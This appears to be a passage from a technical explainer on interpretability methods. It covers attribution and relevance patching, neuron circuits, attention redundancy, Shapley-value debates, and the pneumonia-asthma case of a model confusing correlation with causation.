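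Self-repair also makes attribution patching unreliable when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later components. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the slopes overstate the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward run once for each layer, each time setting the slopes through that layer to zero, and then averaging the absolute values of the estimates. When the compensating layer is the one set to zero, it no longer cancels the direct effect. They examined three neurons that attribution patching had badly underrated and that ranked higher after this correction. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect,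 so its estimate must have been too low for another reason, perhaps because two indirect effects cancelled.

They tested both corrections on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They first measured the real effects by activation patching, then counted how many runs each method would need to find the most important components if a researcher checked them in order of estimated effect. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than any alternative, including replacing components in random groups, and the corrected version generally found components that the plain one missed. The layer-by-layer correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differed from prompt to prompt.

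This is good evidence about rankings, but Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether the estimates were the right size. They also judged the rankings against the effect of replacing one component at a time. A component with a perfect backup counts as unimportant by that standard, so a method that ranks it last is scored as correct.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, from *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score back through the layers. In practice, relevance patching runs the network forward as usual and treats some of the network's internal quantities as constants in the backward run. It takes about as much computation as attribution patching.

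One of these constants is the divisor in layer normalisation. Suppose the residual stream is (6, 8) on one prompt and (−6, 8) on the other. Both have a length of 10, so the logit goes from 0.6 to −0.6, a change of −1.2. The true slope at (6, 8) is 0.064, which predicts a change of 0.064 × −12 = −0.77. With the divisor fixed at 10, the slope is 0.1 and the prediction is exactly −1.2. Nanda recommended fixing the divisor for attribution patching in 2022, and Kramár and colleagues explain that activations from two prompts tend to have similar lengths but different directions. When we remove a component outright, the length changes, and the fixed divisor overstates the effect. In the earlier example, it predicts a fall of 0.3, but the actual fall is 0.25.

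Multiplication requires another rule. Edin and colleagues give the example of a network that multiplies an input of 3 by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the results to get 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to 0 lowers the output by 180, but the slope at 3 is 120, so slope times change gives 360. Relevance patching halves the slope at such products, which is correct here but only approximate when a component affects one factor more than the other.

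Jafari and colleagues tested their estimates on 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to". The model should answer "John", and the other sentence in each pair swaps the names. They correlated the estimates with the effects of real replacements. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match up to scale.

| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
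|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attribution patching | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | Attribution patching | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | Attribution patching | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

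Relevance patching was much better than plain slopes for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models, where the slopes were sometimes useless. But in Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, a correlation of 0.55 to 0.62 means the estimates explain only 30 to 39 per cent of the variation in the real effects. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so estimates that were all double the real effects would still have a correlation of 1.

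Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so their backward pass went through the softmax as usual. Other researchers hold the attention weights constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this and also reverses the direction of the replacement, estimating the effect of restoring activations from the original prompt in a run on the altered prompt. Holding the weights constant avoids the misleading slope of a saturated softmax, but it also leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends.

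### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses relevance patching with constant attention weights to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model chooses the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is correct and "has" is wrong. The output measure m is the difference between the two verbs' logits.

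They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of phrases and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. On 40 other pairs, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and calculated the circuit's faithfulness,

(m with only the circuit − m with all neurons at their averages) / (m for the full model − m with all neurons at their averages).

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full difference. A second test measures how much of the difference the other neurons can still produce after the circuit is removed, and the ideal result is 0.

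Redundancy makes the second check necessary. In the function min(1, x₁ + x₂), when both inputs are 1, a circuit consisting of x₁ alone has a faithfulness of 1 because the output stays at 1 without x₂. But the output also stays at 1 if x₁ is removed instead, which shows that the circuit leaves out a backup, x₂.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both checks. Relevance patching needed one backward run, while integrated gradients took ten and performed worse in almost every setting. Both checks change many neurons at once, so they give much stronger evidence that the circuit includes its own backups than a list of single replacements does. The checks also ran on the original network, where attention could change, so a serious error from holding the weights constant should have lowered the scores. The task is simple, though, with only four sentence patterns.

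A year earlier, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had needed around 50,000 neurons to explain half of Gemma 2 2B's performance on such tasks, but only about 500 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the gap to where one reads the activations. Reading them inside the MLP, before its final multiplication, gave circuits about 100 times smaller than reading them from its output.

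Marks and colleagues also compared slope estimates with the effects of actually replacing their features. Plain attribution patching was accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effects. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there. Plain slopes may therefore be good enough for many small components, but large components near the input need more care.

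Arora and colleagues then traced how the version of Llama trained for chat answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores and sorted 23 of these into six groups by meaning, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's most likely answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

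These tests show that the five groups can control the answer. They don't show how much each group normally contributes, because Arora and colleagues chose a multiplier for each group, and some multipliers were larger than anything in an ordinary run. Scaling the sixth group, "state", didn't change the top answer, but this isn't evidence that the group is unused, since other neurons may have the same function.

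Some neurons have no backup. On most of 50 questions about capitals, changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Redundant positions in one head

Edin and colleagues found that redundancy also occurs inside individual attention heads. Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The first two positions have identical values, each of which would add 1 to the logit at full weight, and the third adds nothing, so the head adds 0.99. We can remove the advantage of either of the first two positions by lowering its score to that of the third.

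| Scores lowered | Head's addition to the logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | |
| First only | 0.981 | −0.009 |
| Second only | 0.981 | −0.009 |
| Both | 0.667 | −0.323 |

When one score falls, the softmax moves its weight to the other position with the same value. The effect of both scores falling together is about 17 times the sum of the two separate effects.

Slopes have the same problem. Let sⱼ be the weight of position j and gⱼ the slope of the logit with respect to that weight. Edin and colleagues show that the slope with respect to the score of position j is

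sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

In the slope for the first position, the second position's term is zero because g is 1 for both. Only the third position's term remains, so the slope is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.005.

In the saturated case with two positions, the slope misestimated the effect of a single replacement, and recomputing the softmax corrected it. But here the recomputed effect for one key, −0.009, is correct. A better estimate can't reveal the redundancy, because the real effect of a single replacement is small.

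Edin and colleagues therefore try to estimate the joint effect. In the backward run, they recompute the softmax with all scores divided by 2, which makes the weights more even. In the example, they become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, and the formula gives a slope of 0.031 instead of 0.005. Multiplying this slope by the change in score of 3.9 and adding the results for both positions gives a predicted fall of 0.24, which is much closer to the joint effect of 0.32 than to the separate effects.

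They searched real models for positions with substantial weight and nearly equal g. They found this kind of redundancy in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and the data. Lowering the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each one alone. Their adjusted slopes matched the joint effect better than ordinary slopes did.

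The full method, called GIM, also holds the divisor in layer normalisation fixed and halves the slopes at products. Most of its advantage seems to come from these two changes. One test removed the words rated most important and measured how far the model's output fell. GIM scored 0.59 on this test with Gemma 2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions. It scored 0.53 without the softmax adjustment, 0.37 without the fixed divisor, and 0.09 without the halving. For several other models and tasks, dropping the softmax adjustment made no difference or improved the score.

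Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the joint effect isn't always the right one to estimate. If an intervention would change only one of the two scores, the small separate effect is the correct answer. Their method assumes that all interacting scores change together, an assumption they call naive.

### Testing components in groups

To find every case of redundancy among n components, we would have to replace every possible group of them. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that this would take 2ⁿ runs, the same number as exact Shapley values. Testing all pairs takes fewer runs but would miss redundancy among three components that can each do the job alone.

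Replacing components in random groups is a compromise, and the result depends on the size of the groups. Suppose we replace each component with probability p and compare the average output with and without x₁ in the group. In the function min(1, x₁ + x₂), replacing x₁ matters only if the group also contains x₂, so its estimated effect is p. With p = 0.5 this is ½, the same as the Shapley value, but with p = 0.01 it is almost zero. Kramár and colleagues treat this dependence on p as a bias because they used random groups to estimate separate effects, but it is useful for finding backups.

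The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, judges methods by the circuits they select. It keeps the highest-ranked components or connections, replaces all the others with their activations from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's logit difference survives. It then averages this faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. Edin and colleagues report these averages on the public test set:

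| Method for ranking connections | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over inputs | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

Actually replacing one connection at a time took too much compute for most of the benchmark. On the three combinations of model and task with results, this method scored 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85, while GIM scored 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47. Measuring each connection's separate effect exactly thus led to worse circuits than GIM's slopes in two of the three cases. We would expect this if connections interact, since the benchmark replaces many of them at once.

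*Matryoshka attribution* trains its scores directly on group replacements. At each training step, it draws a random number k, mostly keeps the k highest-scoring components, and partly or fully replaces the others with their activations from a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's original answer. By September 2026, the method led the benchmark's official ranking with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Those figures aren't comparable with the table because they come from a secret test set, but the method also beat GIM on the public test set.

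However, a circuit that faithfully reproduces the full model's behaviour scores 1 at every size. An average of 5.6 means that the logit difference was typically several times larger than in the full model. A circuit can achieve this by leaving out components that normally reduce this difference. *Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges that very high values at some sizes can hide poor ones at others. Edin and colleagues found that GIM did only about as well as integrated gradients on a second measure from the benchmark, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour.

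## Asthma and pneumonia: when the model's reason is not a cause

Replacing components and rewriting reviews can show that something influences a model's output, but not whether it also influences the real outcome. A 1990s project on pneumonia shows how much that difference can matter.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. One method learned readable rules from hospital records, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

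The rule reflected a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to admit would send them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

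The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers judged them too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. Although they knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network too, they worried that it had learned other such patterns that nobody could see.

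### What the interpretable model displayed

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible but still readable model to one of the project's data sets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9 per cent) died, and describes each by 46 features. The model adds up separate terms:

log odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

The model has one term for each feature and one for each of ten pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and random forests on 4,352 held-out patients.

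Each single-feature term can be drawn as a curve. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, note that a feature's contribution to one prediction is a single point on such a curve. The curve's height at that point gives the level, and its steepness gives the slope. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, climbs steeply from 66, and levels off at about 0.35 in the late eighties. At 90, age therefore contributes a lot to the predicted risk, but one more year changes the risk very little.

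For asthma, level and slope agree because the feature has only two values. The curve was lower for patients with asthma; suppose the difference is 0.4 in log odds. Asthma's contribution, measured against an otherwise identical patient without it, is then −0.4, and changing the entry from "no" to "yes" also changes the log odds by −0.4. This lowers a predicted risk of 10 per cent to 6.9 per cent. The contribution and the change both describe the model correctly, but they would mislead a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient.

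Some invented death rates show how this can happen:

| | Ordinary care | Intensive care | Share in intensive care | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9.4% |
| Asthma | 20% | 6% | 90% | 7.4% |

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous under either kind of care, yet patients with asthma die less often overall. The 46 features didn't include the care patients received, so an accurate model would have to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. In a sense, asthma did protect these patients, because the diagnosis brought them better care. But if the hospital uses the prediction to withhold that care, their risk rises to 20 per cent.

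Whether the model is good therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers it good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict deaths under existing care, while a doctor has to predict what would happen under different care.

Like asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who seem healthy. Skipping the test for a very sick patient would lower the predicted risk without making the patient safer.

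Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by setting the asthma term to zero or having an expert make it positive. With the invented death rates, a term of zero would give patients with asthma a predicted risk of about 9 per cent, still less than half their risk under ordinary care. The expert would need medical knowledge from outside the model to choose a better value.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining is a different repair because it can change the remaining terms. For example, the records also include wheezing, so a retrained model could use it as a proxy for asthma and recover part of the pattern.

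### Two features that are always equal

Proxies also make it harder to say which features a model uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁,

where both features are 0 or 1, are always equal, and are 1 half the time. At the input (1, 1), the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the contributions must add up to 0.5.

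The Shapley values again depend on how we fill in a missing feature. We can draw its value from all the data or only from cases that match the known feature.

| Known features | Average output, correlation ignored | Average output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x₁, x₂** | **0.5, 0** | **0.25, 0.25** |

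The two methods differ only when x₂ alone is known. If we account for the correlation, we can infer from x₂ = 1 that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The contribution of x₂ is then ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, even though the function does not depend on x₂. Researchers call values that account for the correlation "observational" and those that don't "interventional".

### The dispute over missing features

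Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional values are correct. They treat the model as a technical system whose input fields cause its output, whatever causes what outside the computer. Typing a 1 into the field for x₂ doesn't change the field for x₁. If we set the fields in a set S by hand, the others keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

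The right-hand side averages over the remaining fields without regard to the values in S, though the remaining fields stay correlated with one another.

The argument also reverses the usual view of SHAP. In theory, SHAP uses observational values, which its software approximated by ignoring correlations between features. Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation was right, and that researchers who tried to bring it closer to the theory made it worse.

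They also ran experiments on linear models, in which the interventional values had smaller errors. This result adds little to the argument, because they took the correct contribution to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what interventional values give for a linear model.

The main objection is that interventional values require the model's output for inputs that never occur. In the example, the calculation uses f(1, 0) and f(0, 1), although the two features are always equal. Training doesn't control what a model does with such inputs. The four functions below agree on every input in the data, but have different slopes and interventional values:

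| Function | Slopes | Interventional values at (1, 1) | Observational values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | ½, ½ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 11, −10 | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

A critic can say that 5.5 and −5 describe behaviour that would never appear in a real case. A defender can reply that the four programs are still different, and that the difference matters as soon as someone makes a data-entry error or the features stop being equal. Observational values can't be used to detect this difference, because they depend only on what the model does with inputs that occur.

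In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and observational values for studying the process that produced the data.

Their first experiment used a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, reset up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. As with the linear models of Janzing and colleagues, the test favours that ranking by design, because an interventional value in this model is exactly the change caused by resetting the feature to its average.

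In the second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. But interventional values recovered about as many when applied to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

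This supports using observational values to choose genes for further tests, but not treating them as proof that any one gene is a cause, since these values also credit genes that are merely correlated with a cause. In the simulation, every relevant gene was a cause of the response, whereas in real data some features may be effects of the outcome.

Giving credit to unused features can help to detect bias. Chen and colleagues trained a model without body mass index (BMI) to predict death within five years. Observational values still gave BMI some credit because it correlates with features such as waist size. A lender's model could similarly depend on an excluded characteristic, such as ethnicity, through correlated features. Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of correlations can also find such proxies.

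*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to their view that being true to the model is best for most applications. It argues that this separates the model from the population it is used on, which makes the model's effects on real people harder to assess. Researchers still compare the two versions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, calculates both for four prediction tasks based on US census data.

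### What "causal" means in this dispute

Janzing and colleagues call interventional values causal, relying only on the fact that the input fields determine the output. Sarpong and Commey instead classify most attributions, including all gradient-based ones, as associational. They define a causal effect as the change in the prediction after an external intervention on a feature, and they require assumptions about how the data arose.

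The two positions are compatible if they refer to different interventions. Editing one entry in a patient's record doesn't change the other entries, but changing the patient's actual condition may change several at once, just as changing a nurse's gender in LIBERTy also changed the department.

| Intervention | Result of interest | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Change the asthma entry in the record | Predicted risk | The model |
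| Change whether the patient has asthma | Predicted risk | The model, and how asthma affects the other features |
| Change whether the patient has asthma | Actual risk | How asthma affects care and survival |
| Change the care of a patient with asthma | Actual risk | How care affects survival for such patients |

Slopes and interventional values concern the first row, where Sarpong and Commey's label is too sweeping. An exact slope correctly gives the effect of a small change to an input field, whatever process produced the data. Their warning is right for the other three rows. The hospital's decision belongs in the last row and can't be settled by any score for asthma, because the intervention changes the patient's care.

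Respecting correlations doesn't turn an explanation of the model into one of the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a diabetes test in which a patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. Blood glucose is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and 15 per cent of patients have it. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the size of the breakfast has nothing to do with whether a patient has diabetes. From these assumptions, the best possible prediction is

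log odds of diabetes = 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109.3).

If a patient's glucose is 125 after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrates, the probability of diabetes is about 96 per cent. If the same reading follows a breakfast with 60 grams, the probability is about 3 per cent, because the breakfast explains the high glucose. The slope for carbohydrates is therefore negative, and observational Shapley values also associate a larger breakfast with a lower risk, even though eating more wouldn't prevent diabetes.

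Statisticians call this collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, so they become related once we know the glucose reading, even though they are unrelated in the population. In a second simulation, the same bias made a high BMI seem to protect against diabetes, even though high BMI was a cause of diabetes in that simulation.

### Evidence for a claim about the world

The most direct way to learn how intensive care affects pneumonia patients with asthma would be to give it to a random half of them and compare the two groups' death rates. Random assignment would make the groups similar on average in everything except care. But withholding treatment that doctors believe saves lives would be unethical, and Caruana and colleagues note that experiments that would remove such biases from medical data are usually unethical.

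The alternative is to combine existing records with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose that the severity of the pneumonia influences both the care that patients receive and their chance of survival, and that nothing else influences both. For patients with asthma, the risk under care c is then

P(death | do(care = c)) = Σₛ P(death | care = c, severity = s) × P(severity = s).

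The formula compares patients of equal severity, then averages the results over the distribution of severity among all patients with asthma. Without this adjustment, ordinary care might look safe only because doctors reserved it for mild cases.

The calculation requires records of care and severity, and some patients at every severity who received each kind of care. If nearly all patients with asthma went to intensive care, there may be too few who didn't. Researchers can check the data for this problem, but not for unrecorded factors that influenced both care and survival. They have to rely on medical knowledge to assume there were none, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

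### Causal Shapley values

Causal variants of the Shapley value use a causal graph to compute the explanation. Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed a variant in 2020 that intervenes on real features, lets the effects spread to other features, and averages the model's prediction. In 2022, Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley, which uses the real outcome instead of the model's prediction.

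*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) works through an example in which X causes M and M causes Y. A model predicts M as 0.5X + 0.5Y. When X and Y are both 1, the observational values are about 0.31 for X and 0.19 for Y, and the causal values of the 2020 type are 0.375 and 0.125. Y gets a nonzero causal value because the model uses it, even though changing Y would not change M, so causal values of this type explain the prediction rather than the outcome.

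In the breakfast example, do-Shapley gives zero to both features, because neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe consider this unsatisfactory, since glucose is informative about the disease. Their own variant, cc-Shapley, sets the other features by intervention but only observes the feature it scores:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

They average this difference over the sets S with the usual Shapley weights. Breakfast then scores zero, and glucose still gets a nonzero score. This removes the collider bias, but a nonzero score doesn't show that a feature is a cause, since glucose isn't one. The scores also no longer have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

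Even do-Shapley with a correct graph could mislead the hospital. If nothing else influences both asthma and survival, the invented death rates imply that asthma lowers the risk of death from 9.4 to 7.4 per cent under the old admission policy. The method would therefore correctly give asthma a negative value, but sending patients with asthma home would endanger them.

These methods also require a lot of computation. In its basic form, cc-Shapley needs two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, which would be more than a quadrillion models for the 46 pneumonia features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the computation for do-Shapley by using the graph to group equivalent sets of features, but leaves the effect of errors in the graph to future research.

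The graph is the harder requirement. Martin and Haufe assume that it is known and omits no common causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) fits equations for the whole causal system, which can allow for some unmeasured common causes, but the analyst still has to state the causal assumptions. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns the graph from patterns of dependence between variables in the data, which can leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, for instance, we can't tell from the records whether x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₁, or something else causes both.
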